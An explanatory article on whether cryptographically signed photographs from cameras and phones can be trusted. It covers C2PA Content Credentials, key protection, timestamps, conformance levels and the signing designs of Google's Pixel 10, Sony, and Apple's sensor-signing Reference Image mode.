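# Can a camera's signature be trusted? Signed photographs and the record of broken security hardware

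## How a camera signs a photograph, and what the signature claims

A signing camera is a digital camera or phone that digitally signs each photograph as it takes it. Anyone who later receives the file can use the signature to check what kind of device it came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The main open standard for such signatures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a joint effort of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. Its signed records, which can accompany photos, videos and sound files, are called Content Credentials.

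Signing a file requires a secret number, the signing key, and anyone who obtains it can sign whatever they like. A company that signs files in a data centre can guard the key with locked rooms and trusted staff, but a camera maker has to put the key inside the cameras it sells, and the buyer may be a forger. Largely for this reason, the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) calls signing on a user's own offline device "generally the least secure" arrangement.

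### Friedman's camera, and Leica's

The idea dates from November 1993, when Gary Friedman of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published *The trustworthy digital camera* (1993). His patent application of the same month, *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images* (1993), sets out the design. Each camera holds its own private key inside a "probe-proof" microprocessor, whose contents nobody can read once it leaves the factory. The camera computes a short digest of the image file, encrypts the digest with the private key and saves the result, the signature, with the picture. The matching public key appears on the camera's nameplate, where it also serves as the serial number, and in a list that the manufacturer publishes. Swapping in a chip with a home-made key would not help a forger, because its signatures would not match any key on the list.

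Friedman acknowledged the limits of his scheme and anticipated much of the later argument about signing cameras. He thought a determined saboteur might eventually crack a camera's key, so he gave each camera a different key to confine the damage to that camera. He wanted the camera to record the lens's focusing distance in a coloured border around each picture, to help catch people who passed off a close-up photograph of a doctored print as an original. He also conceded that people would always be able to lie with false perspectives and misleading captions.

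The first camera with Content Credentials, the Leica M11-P, came thirty years later. Leica's press release *New: Leica M11-P* (2023) announced it on 26 October 2023, priced at €8,950, with a special chipset for storing certificates from the German Federal Printing Office. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also counts it as the first consumer camera to ship with C2PA's system. Leica promised "unalterable and verifiable proof" of the camera model, the manufacturer and the attributes of the image.

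### From light to a signed file

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flooded street with a camera of this kind. Light falls on the sensor, a grid of millions of cells that each measure brightness, usually through a coloured filter. The camera's processor then fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, adjusts the contrast and compresses the result into a JPEG file. In the usual design, the camera signs this finished file and not the raw readings, so anyone relying on the signature has to trust everything that happens between the sensor and the signing step.

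The camera then computes a hash of the picture. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the functions that C2PA uses, returns 256 bits. If a single pixel changes, about half of those bits flip. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one, and guessing would take about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 10^77.

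The hash goes into the signature. Write *m* for the bytes to sign, *H* for the hash function, *sk* for the secret signing key and *pk* for the public key that goes with it. The camera computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)).

A person who later receives a file *m′* runs Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m′*), *s*). The answer is yes only if *s* came from the matching secret key and the two hashes agree. The public key lets anyone check signatures, but it gives no practical help in making them. (Friedman described signing as encrypting the hash with the private key, and many accounts still do. That picture fits one family of schemes, and others use different arithmetic to the same end.)

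According to *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (2025), a white paper from the coalition's technical working group, a camera using C2PA first writes a set of statements called assertions, two of which are compulsory. One lists what has happened to the file, which for a new photograph is only that the camera created it. The other, the hard binding, contains the hash of the picture. The camera then hashes the assertions, lists those hashes in a short document called the claim, and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG.

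A forger who alters a pixel of the flood picture therefore makes it stop matching the hard binding. If the forger rewrites the hard binding to fit, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger rewrites the claim as well, the signature fails, and only the holder of the secret key can make a valid one.

The signature protects only the bytes that the hash covers, and the hash doesn't cover the whole file. It has to skip at least the manifest, which sits inside the file it describes. Since version 2.2, of May 2025, C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, has also let the hash leave out a file's traditional metadata sections, where cameras store details such as location. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which had put that information in the excluded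 range, and a validator displayed the false location without any warning.

### Whose key, and when

So far the recipient knows only that the holder of some key signed the picture, and anyone can generate a pair of keys in a moment. Friedman relied on the manufacturer's public list of keys. C2PA uses certificates, the same kind that web browsers use to recognise a bank's website. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain product or device. Another authority may certify the first, and so on up a chain that ends with an authority on the trust list, the set of authorities that checking software accepts.

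C2PA introduced its official trust list in January 2024 and now runs it through a conformance program, which also grades how well each product protects its signing. Before that, implementers used an interim list. In a notice on its trust lists, C2PA set 1 January 2026 as the date for freezing the interim list, but a photograph signed while an interim certificate was in force stays valid under the older rules.

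Each certificate has an expiry date, and an authority can withdraw trust in it sooner by revoking it, for instance after learning that somebody has stolen the key. The person checking a photograph therefore needs to know when the camera signed it. The camera's own clock is not reliable evidence of that time, because the owner may be able to set it.

A trusted timestamp solves part of this. The camera, or later software, sends a hash to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. The result shows that the signature already existed at that time, but not when the photograph was taken. According to C2PA's FAQ, a camera without a connection can still sign with a locally stored key. The photographer can add a timestamp afterwards if the certificate has not expired. Without a timestamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires, so the specification's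 statement that a camera's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely" is true only if someone obtains a timestamp before then.

Even then, someone can strip a timestamp and substitute a later one, as C2PA acknowledges in its threat analysis, *Security Considerations*. The later stamp still correctly shows that the file existed by that date. But a viewer who takes it for the date of the event could believe that a politician made a remark after a piece of news when the remark came first.

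The software that runs all these checks is called a validator, and C2PA defines three levels for its verdicts. A file is *well-formed* if the validator can read the manifest without errors. It is *valid* if the hashes and signature also match, and the certificate was within its validity dates and had not been revoked. It is *trusted* if the certificate also chains up to an authority on the trust list. However, Golaszewski and colleagues point out that the specifications make the revocation check optional for privacy reasons, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal who is looking at what.

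### Where the key sits

Designers have four broad choices for where to keep the signing key. The cheapest is the ordinary memory that holds the camera's built-in software. This protects the key from people who have only the photographs, but not from anyone who manages to read the memory.

A trusted execution environment offers more protection. It is an isolated area of the main processor where code can use the key, but the rest of the device, including the operating system, cannot read it. This protection should hold even if an attacker has taken over the ordinary software. Young and colleagues consider the problem "relatively tractable" on phones, because Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the system's restrictions and can shield the signing software from other apps and from the owner. They are much more pessimistic about personal computers, where the owner usually has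 full administrative control.

A secure element is a small, separate chip built to hold keys and protect them from software attacks and from attackers who open the case and probe the circuits. The camera's processor sends the chip a hash and gets back a signature, and the key never leaves the chip. Friedman's probe-proof microprocessor is an early version of the idea. In computers, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can be a chip or firmware, does a similar job.

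The remaining option is to sign in the image sensor. If the sensor signs its readings before they leave the chip, a false picture inserted on the way to the processor will carry no valid signature. C2PA lists such insertion among the hardware attacks it expects, and Apple's sensor signing addresses the same part of the path. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes an arrangement in between, in which the sensor proves its identity and sends its data along a protected path to a trusted execution environment, which processes and signs the picture. When the sensor itself signs, turning its readings into a photograph still changes every byte, so a later component must attest to that processing.

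The recipient can't tell from any of these storage places alone what software was running when the key was used to sign. Attestation is meant to provide that information. The hardware signs a report that identifies the device and the software it is running. C2PA's *Attestation in the C2PA Framework* describes a scheme in which a separate service, such as Google's Play Integrity, evaluates the report, and its verdict goes into the manifest. A good attestation can reassure the recipient that the maker's own unmodified software signed the photograph. But the report is itself signed with a key in a device that the same owner holds, so it is only as reliable as the protection around that second key.

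### Three ways to a false photograph with a good signature

Key extraction means copying the secret key out of the hardware that is supposed to protect it. The forger can then sign any file on any computer, without the camera, and can give the key to others. C2PA's *Security Considerations* acknowledges that such forgeries pass validation until the authority revokes the certificate and the people checking photographs learn of it. The one built-in limit is that the forger can pose only as the signer whose key leaked. The harm is small if that signer is a single camera, but if many cameras share the key, revoking it may also invalidate genuine photographs.

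Key misuse means making the hardware sign something false without extracting the key. A secure element that receives a hash cannot check whether it came from a photograph of a street or a generated image. Young and colleagues find that most platforms have hardware that prevents a key from being copied out, but that the protections against an unauthorised program *using* the key are "very limited". Their finding concerns user-controlled devices in general, and a closed camera gives its owner fewer ways to interfere with it than a PC does. Even so, whether a camera's signature can be trusted depends on more than the strength of its chip.

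Recapture means displaying a false scene on a screen, or printing it, and photographing it with a genuine signing camera. It requires no attack on the hardware. C2PA gives the example of a picture taken of a high-definition television. Vilesov, Tian and colleagues tested recapture in *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024), using ProofMode, a phone app that implements the C2PA standard, as a stand-in for camera hardware. They photographed an AI-generated image with the app, and the resulting file passed verification even though every component had worked as designed. The researchers suggest that depth sensors or several lenses could help a camera tell a flat surface from a real scene, but they add that people have many honest reasons to photograph flat things, such as paintings and documents.

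### What a valid signature establishes

C2PA's promises are narrower than its publicity might suggest. The *Security Considerations* promises that validation will detect tampering with the manifest and attempts to move a manifest from one picture to another. It offers no protection against someone removing the manifest. Golaszewski and colleagues reduce this to two security claims, that validators can detect changes to the credential and changes to the covered parts of the file. They argue that the current specifications fail to secure even those.

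The promises also rest on stated assumptions. C2PA assumes that attackers can see every published photograph and manifest, and can use signing software as an ordinary customer would. It assumes that they do not have the private keys, although they may try to get them. It excludes quantum computers and any attack that works by defeating the security of a non-C2PA technology. Shostack + Friends' *C2PA Threat Modeling*, a commentary on an earlier version of the document, notes that one of the listed threats, forgery with a stolen key, directly violates the assumption that attackers have no keys.

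Read charitably, the assumption describes where an attacker starts, and the threat describes where the attacker might end up. Either way, the standard's mathematics protects a photograph if the key stays secret and the device signs only what it should. Whether a particular camera meets those conditions depends on its hardware and software, and C2PA leaves that engineering to manufacturers, subject to the requirements of its conformance program.

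When a validator reports a photograph as trusted, the recipient can conclude that a key certified for this product signed these bytes and that the bytes have not changed since. With a trusted timestamp, the recipient can also conclude that they were signed no later than a given date. The photojournalist's flood picture may well deserve more confidence, but that has to come from elsewhere, such as knowing the photographer or seeing other pictures of the same street.

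The signature does not establish that the scene was real, or that the caption and other statements in the manifest are true. Young and colleagues stress that a manifest can validate even when its assertions are inaccurate, because validation shows only that nobody has altered them since the signing. C2PA's *Content Credentials Explainer* also states that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

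Some of the confusion comes from the word "authenticity", which is in the coalition's name. C2PA's glossary defines it as a set of facts that cryptography can show to be free of tampering. Friedman (1994), in the conference version of *The trustworthy digital camera*, used "authenticate" in much the same way, for checking that nobody has altered a message or forged the sender's identity. Golaszewski and colleagues use "authenticity" in a sense closer to the everyday one. They mean that the content truthfully represents events in the world, which a C2PA signature does not prove. Leica advertises that special hardware "ensures the picture's authenticity", and customers will probably understand the word in its everyday sense.

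A missing credential does not show whether a photograph is genuine. Attaching one is voluntary, most cameras in use cannot do it, and many websites strip the manifest from uploaded pictures.

People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about how far to trust the signature. Some device makers and their supporters think the ordinary hardware protection in good phones and cameras is enough. Others argue that signing must happen in the image sensor, because otherwise a forger can feed a false picture to a signing chip that is working correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA's signatures for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Young and colleagues would give a camera's signature limited weight, in proportion to how well that camera protects its signing.

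## The case that protected phones and cameras are good enough

The companies that build on C2PA claim that a signed photograph is much better evidence than an unsigned one when it comes from a good phone or camera, with its key in protected hardware and its software in order. They do not claim that nobody can fool their devices. C2PA calls Content Credentials "not a cure-all for misinformation" and expects people to use them alongside fact-checking, media literacy and forensic tools. Lynch and Hanna (2025) make a similarly limited claim for Google's approach in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*.

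Laws on synthetic media have often required labels on AI-made pictures. Lynch and Hanna cite research on what they call the implied truth effect, in which people wrongly conclude that unlabelled pictures are not AI-made when only AI pictures carry labels. So Google wants to sign ordinary photographs too, and to divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. That division is useful only if credentials are hard to fake.

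### Two assurance levels

C2PA set up its conformance program to provide that assurance. The program had a soft launch in June 2025, according to *Raising the bar for trust* from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials and publishes free tools for them. *Raising the bar for trust* compares the program to the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi schemes, which check that devices from different makers work together. C2PA's program covers certificate authorities, validators and "generator products", which are devices or software that create credentials. Only generator products receive a security grade, called the assurance level.

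C2PA began with the threats listed in its *Security Considerations*, turned them into security objectives, and defined requirements that meet those objectives to different degrees. The requirements cover the signing key, the software environment that produces the credential, and the picture and its assertions as they move through the device. Makers can choose their own engineering as long as the result has the required properties. The detailed rules are in the *Generator Product Security Requirements* and the *Certificate Policy*.

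Products can have one of two levels so far. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines a product's level as the degree of confidence that the claims it signs "reflect its intended behavior". A high level is therefore a reason to be more confident that a camera worked as its maker designed it.

SSL.com, a certificate authority that sells C2PA certificates, explains in *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions* that Level 1 allows the signing key to sit in ordinary software, which suits editing programs and cloud services. Level 2 requires dedicated hardware, such as a secure element, to protect the key. Lynch and Hanna add that Level 2 requires "verifiable, difficult-to-forge evidence" about the device, backed by a hardware root of trust, a component that the other security checks rely on and that ordinary software cannot alter.

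SSL.com recommends Level 2 for cameras and phones. But DigiCert, another certificate authority, offers camera makers Level 1 certificates, with the certificate and private key stored on the camera (*Issue C2PA claim signing certificates*). A camera can therefore conform fully to C2PA's program at the lower level. A recipient who knows only that a "conforming camera" signed a picture cannot assume that a secure chip held the key.

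The certificate authority records the device's protection level in a special field of each signing certificate, which travels with the photograph. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product based on its overall design, but an individual device may receive a certificate at a lower level. Young and colleagues advise giving a camera's signature weight in proportion to the camera's protection, and anyone who wants to do so can start from this field if their validator displays it.

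### How a product earns its level

A company that wants a grade signs a legal agreement with C2PA and describes its product's security architecture in a template. According to SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, this description typically covers how the product generates its keys, where it stores them and what prevents unauthorised signing. The program's staff work through any questions with the applicant. A successful product goes on a public list, and its maker takes a letter of conformance to a certificate authority.

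Cost is a small obstacle to getting a lower-level certificate. Since June 2026, SSL.com has offered a free tier with one Level 1 certificate, valid for a year, and 2,500 trusted timestamps, as it advertises in *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*. But a forger can't simply order a certificate, because only approved products qualify. DigiCert (2026) compares the approval process to product certification and says it includes a technical and security evaluation.

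Golaszewski and colleagues dispute that description. They write that certification relies largely on companies' reports about themselves, and that nobody examines a product's functionality or source code. In the abstract of their full study, they go further and say the program certifies products "without technical review or defined requirements".

The second charge is too broad for cameras. The researchers studied version 0.1 of the program, and in their own summary they limit the complaint about missing security requirements to validators. C2PA does publish such requirements for generator products such as cameras. The first charge is harder to answer. C2PA says the program allows for third-party testing, and SSL.com mentions "architecture and interoperability testing", but checking that two products can read each other's files is different from hiring a laboratory to break into one. DigiCert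 and SSL.com also earn money from the certificates that approved products need.

The better argument for C2PA's side rests on what it calls dynamic evidence. Static evidence is an analysis of the product's architecture, which a company can get wrong or exaggerate. Dynamic evidence covers the security state of the actual implementation when the authority issues a certificate. If a device can prove that state with its own hardware, the authority does not always have to trust the maker's paperwork.

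### A photograph on the Pixel 10

Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, and it shows what dynamic evidence can look like. Strictly speaking, the grade belongs to the Pixel Camera app running on that phone. The app attaches credentials to every JPEG photograph it takes. (Hanna, who co-wrote Google's account of the design, also co-chairs the C2PA task force that developed the program. Such overlap is common in industry standards, but it's worth knowing when Google cites the grade as a recommendation.)

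Suppose the photojournalist at the flooded street is carrying a Pixel 10. Its main processor, the Tensor G5, supports the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a technique that gives each stage of the start-up software an identity that depends on its code. If someone alters a stage, its identity changes, and the phone can no longer identify itself as running the original software. A second system, Remote Key Provisioning, lets Google supply the phone with attestation certificates over the network. Lynch and Hanna say that together these systems eliminate "the most common forms of abuse on Android".

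The phone then generates and stores a signing key inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip. The chip is certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories test security products. Its rating for resistance to attack, AVA_VAN.5, is the highest on the scheme's scale and covers attackers with a lot of skill and resources. C2PA doesn't require a laboratory to attack the whole phone before approving it, but the chip that holds the key has undergone this kind of testing.

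The key is of no use until somebody certifies it. The phone sends the matching public key to Google's C2PA certificate authority, together with an attestation. From this the authority can check:

- that it is dealing with a genuine physical device, which started securely into a certified version of Android;
- how recently the operating system, the start-up software and the firmware received security patches;
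- which app asked for the key, and whether it is a registered app from a trusted developer;
- that the private key really originated inside the security chip.

The authority issues a certificate only after these checks. The photographer doesn't need an account, and Google says its authority doesn't log internet addresses or other information that could tie a certificate to a person.

When the photojournalist presses the shutter, the phone signs the picture with a key that has its own certificate and is never used for another picture. Google chose this for privacy. If a phone signed all its pictures with one key, the shared key would let anyone connect a photograph that a person posted anonymously with one posted under their real name.

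The arrangement also limits what a forger could do with a copied key. If the key had already signed a photograph, its certificate would be one that Google intended for exactly one image, and the forger could not pass it off as the key to a whole model range. To produce forgeries in quantity, the forger would have to keep passing the attestation checks to get new certificates. The drawback is that investigators who identify one false picture cannot use its public key to find others from the same phone.

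Finally, the photograph needs a timestamp, but the photojournalist may have no signal to get one. Google therefore built a timestamp authority into the phone. The Tensor processor keeps a clock in a secure environment, separate from the one the owner can set, and synchronises it regularly while the phone is online. This clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on, so the phone can sign and date a picture when it is taken.

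This solves a real problem, but the recipient now has to trust a timestamp from a device the photographer carries instead of one from an independent authority. That timestamp is only as reliable as the device's clock is well protected.

### Google's own condition

Lynch and Hanna write, however, that the security of any claim is "fundamentally dependent on the integrity of the application ...". That integrity depends on keeping both up to date with security patches.

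The condition matters because the Titan M2's excellent rating covers attempts to extract keys or tamper with them, but not key misuse. If an attacker took control of the camera app or the operating system and the phone still passed attestation, the genuine chip could sign a false picture with a genuine key. Attestation reduces this risk considerably. It excludes phones whose owners have replaced the operating system in ways the hardware can detect, and Google can use the patch dates to reject phones that lack recent security updates.

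This evidence can't reveal a flaw that nobody has found yet. It may also be slightly out of date by the time someone takes a picture, because the authority checks the phone when it issues the certificate and the phone uses the certificate later. A forgery involving a Pixel came to light in 2026, so the risk is not purely theoretical.

### Sony opens its service to individuals

Until late 2026, photographers generally had to work for a news organisation to get this kind of signature from a Sony camera. Sony began field trials with newsrooms in 2023 and later supplied its system for daily reporting and international sporting events. It opened the service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, as Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*.

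Sony's signing licence costs $24.99 a year and works on ten models: the Alpha 1, Alpha 1 II, Alpha 9 III, Alpha 7 IV, Alpha 7 V, Alpha 7R V, Alpha 7R VI, Alpha 7S III, FX3 and FX30. The photographer has to activate it before taking the pictures. It covers only still images, as JPEG or raw files. Sony added video verification in March 2026, but so far only for news organisations.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a reporting service to the signature. The photographer uploads a picture to Camera Verify, and Sony issues a report at a web address that anyone can open. The report can show that a Sony camera took the picture, when it was taken, what edits followed and who issued the report, without revealing the original image. It can also use depth information from the moment of exposure to show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a screen, although this check is sometimes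 inconclusive. A free plan allows one report a month after an introductory bonus of 30, and paid plans allow 30 a month for $7.99 or 100 a month for $19.99.

Google emphasises the phone's ability to prove its own condition, while Sony emphasises extra evidence about the scene and a report that a client or picture editor can read without special software. Sony acknowledges in a footnote that Camera Verify checks how a photograph was made, not whether it shows what people claim.

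### Who else ships signing

Other makers' progress has been uneven. In *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), PetaPixel complained that the phone makers had made things worse, and called Samsung's approach on the Galaxy S25 "extremely misguided". It also listed Fujifilm among the companies that had begun adding support in 2024, but according to Stout, Fujifilm had not released anything by December 2026. Canon launched a system in May 2026 that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history.

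| Maker | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | Signs every JPEG from the Pixel 10's own camera app, at Level 2 |
| Leica | Builds signing into several cameras |
| Sony | Sells signing for stills to anyone with a compatible camera; video for news organisations only |
| Canon | Offers a system to news organisations |
| Nikon | Suspended its service in 2025 after a security flaw and has not restored it |
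| Fujifilm, Panasonic | Support the standard but have released no product |

A maker's name is a poor guide to a device's assurance level. The Leica M11-P, for example, went on sale about twenty months before the levels existed, so its original certificates could not have included one. SSL.com notes that validators no longer have to accept signatures that depend on the interim trust list, so they may reach different verdicts on photographs from such early devices.

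Signed pictures are still very rare in circulation. *C2PA content credentials*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 15 of the 6,845 images IPTC had fetched and checked by July 2026 carried a credential, or 0.22%. That figure understates how many pictures start out with a credential, because many websites remove it. But it also includes credentials from any source, such as editing software, so the share of signed camera originals could be even lower.

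### The argument from cost

The practical argument for these devices is that they make forgery expensive. Suppose that finding a way to forge a device's signature costs *F*, that each forgery then costs a further *c*, and that the method works *n* times before someone puts a stop to it. The average cost of a forgery is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

For an ordinary unsigned fake, *F* is close to zero, because anyone can use an image generator. Putting the key in a chip like the Titan M2 raises *F*, perhaps greatly, for a forger who wants to steal the key. Giving each photograph its own key keeps *n* small for a stolen key. Someone who wants to embarrass a neighbour, or to get attention with a fake picture of a flood, will post the picture without a credential rather than steal a key.

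That is probably true of most people who make fake pictures, and it's the strongest part of the case, but it rests more on common sense than on measurement. The *Security Considerations*, from which C2PA derived its requirements, expressly excludes assessing how likely the threats are. Deterring casual forgers from adding a credential also helps only if viewers notice that it is missing, and they have no reason to notice when only about one picture in 450 carries a manifest.

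People who want to prove that their own pictures are genuine therefore benefit most today. A photojournalist with a Pixel 10 or a licensed Sony can give an editor evidence that an ordinary fraudster would struggle to fake. That evidence is useful even if not every photographer owns such a camera.

The argument is weakest if a forger has found a way to make the phone's own software sign false pictures while still passing attestation. One key per photograph then does little to limit *n*, because the same method might work repeatedly until Google fixed the flaw. The case therefore depends heavily on how quickly the makers can repair faults.

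There is some evidence that the protection can be improved. Golaszewski and colleagues, among C2PA's sharpest critics, report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, incorporate some of their suggestions. Google can also update its phones over the network and see from the attestation which ones have installed the patches. Lynch and Hanna say Google is working with C2PA on higher assurance levels that would move more protection into hardware.

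But the same critics say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Nikon's case is more discouraging for camera owners. Nikon responded to its flaw by suspending the service, which stopped the camera from producing new credentials for honest photographers as well as forgers. The service had still not returned by December 2026.

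## The case for signing inside the image sensor

The Pixel 10's security chip protects its key well, but it signs a picture only after the phone's software has processed it. Apple tries to close this gap with Apple Reference Image, a camera mode announced on 9 September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max. In this mode, the image sensor signs its own readings before any other part of the phone receives them.

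Apple (2026) advertised the feature as a way to "prove the authenticity of a photo". *Apple Reference Image*, the design account that Apple (2026) published six days later, promises more specifically that a reference image is "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera", and that it dates from a particular period. The design also aims to preserve this guarantee if an attacker takes over the phone's software, and to stop outsiders from working out that two pictures came from the same phone.

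### Why Apple thinks other cameras sign too late

Before a picture becomes a finished JPEG, it travels along a connection inside the device and then through a lot of software. Apple identifies two possible attacks along this path. A forger could feed false pixel data into the connection, or take control of the operating system and change the picture before it is signed. In both cases, the signing chip works as designed and the signature is valid.

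*Signing Right Away*, an October 2025 white paper by Yejun Jang, explains the first weakness in more detail. Sensors usually send pixels to the processor over a standard connection called MIPI CSI-2, normally without encryption or authentication. The processor therefore treats whatever arrives as the output of its own sensor. A forger has to get inside the device to exploit this, but suitable hardware is sold openly. Ordinary C2PA software would then sign the false picture.

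Google's engineers more or less concede the second weakness, since they make every claim depend on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

Some of Apple's other criticisms are less fair. Apple says that earlier systems take the time from the device's general operating system, but the Pixel 10 has a protected clock. Apple also says that other companies' systems require a photographer or institution to vouch for a picture with their own credentials, but the Pixel 10 gives each photograph its own key without requiring an account. Apple's main criticism does apply to the Pixel, because it signs photographs after processing them.

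Signing the raw readings alone isn't enough, because turning them into a photograph changes the data, and viewers then can't check the sensor's signature against the picture they see. Apple's solution is for the phone to make what Apple calls a "secure digital negative", which Apple's servers later develop into a viewable picture.

### Making the negative

The signing key originates in the sensor. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor generates its own pair of keys when it first starts up on the factory line, and never releases the private one. Apple certifies only the public key, so it has no copy of the private key to lose. (Gregory has worked for years on trustworthy cameras at the human rights group WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch.)

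When the photographer switches to Reference mode, the sensor restarts using secure boot, which lets only approved software run. In this mode, the sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and its own firmware cannot modify the pixels. It skips the steps that normally fill in the colours, adjust the tones and compress the file.

Write *r* for the raw readings, *d* for the details that the sensor itself records, and *a* for a recent time token, which the phone has obtained from Apple. In simplified form, the sensor computes

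*s*₁ = Sign(*sk*₁, *H*(*r*, *d*, *a*)),

where *sk*₁ is the sensor's private key. An attacker who has taken over the operating system can delete the negative or refuse to pass it on. But changing a single reading in *r* makes *s*₁ fail, and the attacker doesn't have *sk*₁ to make a new signature.

A few details, such as the focal length and the boundaries of the digital zoom, come from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave, a protected processor that handles the iPhone's most sensitive keys, signs these separately. These details cannot alter the pixel values, but they matter because zooming in can leave an important part of the scene out of the picture. According to Gregory, the zoom and exposure values come from software. They deserve a little less confidence than the pixels, even with the Enclave's signature.

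Most photographers will not want to publish everything in the negative. According to an Apple warning quoted by a reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog, a Reference mode photo shared before it is developed may include the phone's serial number and the whole frame, regardless of the zoom setting.

### Two bounds on the time

An ordinary trusted timestamp shows only that a signature existed by a certain time. Apple adds a lower bound. The phone regularly asks Apple's timestamp service for a signed token and keeps the latest one. Apple says this happens every 15 minutes on average worldwide, depending on network conditions. The sensor signs the token together with the pixels, so it must have made the signature after Apple issued the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second timestamp, which provides the upper bound. If *t* is the time of capture, the recipient learns that

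*t*(lower) ≤ *t* ≤ *t*(upper).

Suppose the photojournalist's iPhone received a token at 11:52, took the flood picture at 12:03 and obtained the second timestamp at 12:04. The recipient then knows that the camera captured the picture between 11:52 and 12:04. This helps expose one of the simplest deceptions, presenting an old flood as today's. The second timestamp alone can't expose it, because it shows only that the picture was taken before 12:04.

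Setting the phone's clock wrong doesn't help a forger, because neither bound comes from it. Staying offline widens the interval but keeps it correct. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that if the phone has no connection, it can add the upper bound later. A photographer who lost signal at 9:00 on Monday and regained it at 18:00 on Thursday would have a window of three days and nine hours. The Pixel's internal clock would give a much more precise time for the same picture, but the recipient would have to trust the phone.

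### Developing the picture on Apple's servers

The negative stays on the phone until the photographer chooses to develop it. The phone then uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data they process. According to TechSpot, the servers check the signatures from the sensor and the Secure Enclave, then confirm that both components belong to the same iPhone and that approved software is handling the picture. They fill in the colours, adjust the tones and produce a JPEG, which Apple's signing service then signs.

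Apple uses a composite signature that combines RSA-3072, a long-established method, with ML-DSA-87, a newer one designed to resist quantum computers. Normally both parts must be valid, so a forger would have to defeat both methods. This matters if a court might examine the picture decades later.

The photographer ends up with the normal iPhone photo, which they can edit as they like, and the reference image. If they erase a bystander from the normal photo, the bystander is still in the reference image. After development, the phone moves the negative to its deleted photos and permanently deletes it 30 days later unless the photographer restores it.

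The same Apple signature appears on every reference image, so it doesn't identify a camera. Recipients rely on a key kept in Apple's data centre, where it is easier to guard than in a device that a forger can buy. Someone who copied a sensor's key would still have to submit every forged negative to Apple, which could reject it. But Apple's signing key is far more valuable than any one sensor's key, because its theft could bring every reference image under suspicion.

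The phone uploads the picture because turning raw readings into a photograph requires complicated software, and Apple wants that software to run where a compromised phone can't affect it. Apple explained this in an account published the week after the announcement. On the day of the announcement, the Mac software developer Tsai (2026) had written in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* that he didn't understand why the feature needed servers. Apple also wants outsiders to be able to check the processing, and experts can examine the software, according to a passage quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026).

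### The alternative of keeping everything on the phone

*Signing Right Away* presents an alternative to an upload. Its design develops the picture and signs a C2PA manifest in a trusted execution environment on the device's main processor. The sensor encrypts the pixel data before sending it there and attaches a message authentication code, a short tag that reveals any change made in transit. Sequence numbers prevent anyone from reinserting an old frame.

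Much of Jang's proposal resembles a framework that the MIPI Alliance, an industry standards group, developed mainly for cars, where a driving computer must verify that its camera data is genuine. That framework protects the data only as far as the processor. The proposal extends the protection to a finished file that anyone can check.

This would let photographers sign a finished picture offline, without sending it to anyone, and existing C2PA software could read the result.

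The disadvantage of this design is that its security depends on the trusted execution environment. The sensor and processor share the secret used to make message authentication codes, so whoever can check a code can also make one. An attacker who took control of the trusted execution environment could therefore invent pixel data, process it and sign it. In Apple's design, the sensor makes a digital signature with its own private key, and taking over the main processor does not reveal that key.

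| | Pixel 10 | *Signing Right Away* | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First protection of the pixels | Signature on the finished JPEG | Authenticated link from the sensor | Signature in the sensor |
| Place of processing | Phone's camera software | Trusted execution environment | Apple's servers |
| Home of the final signing key | Security chip in the phone | Trusted execution environment | Apple's signing service |
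| Evidence of time | Protected clock in the phone | Trusted hardware in the device | Two timestamps from Apple |

Apple's arrangement looks stronger against an owner who attacks their own phone, the hardest kind of forger for these schemes to stop, but it depends much more on Apple's servers.

### Precautions against a break

Apple says it built a revocation system because "no security system is perfect", and some of its other precautions also assume that an attacker might defeat part of the phone.

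First, a factory record pairs each sensor with the Secure Enclave in the same handset, and the servers check this pairing before they develop a negative. A sensor's key is therefore of little use alone, because a forger also needs a signature from the matching Enclave.

Apple also tests whether the raw data looks as if it came from one of its sensors. Real sensors have physical properties that are hard to imitate exactly. For example, if a cell collects *N* photons on average, the number varies from one exposure to the next by about √*N*, so the noise differs predictably between bright and dark parts of a picture. Apple keeps its tests secret. Gregory says only that an AI model scores each picture for the characteristics Apple expects, and that Apple keeps a running score for each sensor. If a camera's pictures drift far enough from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke all of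 them.

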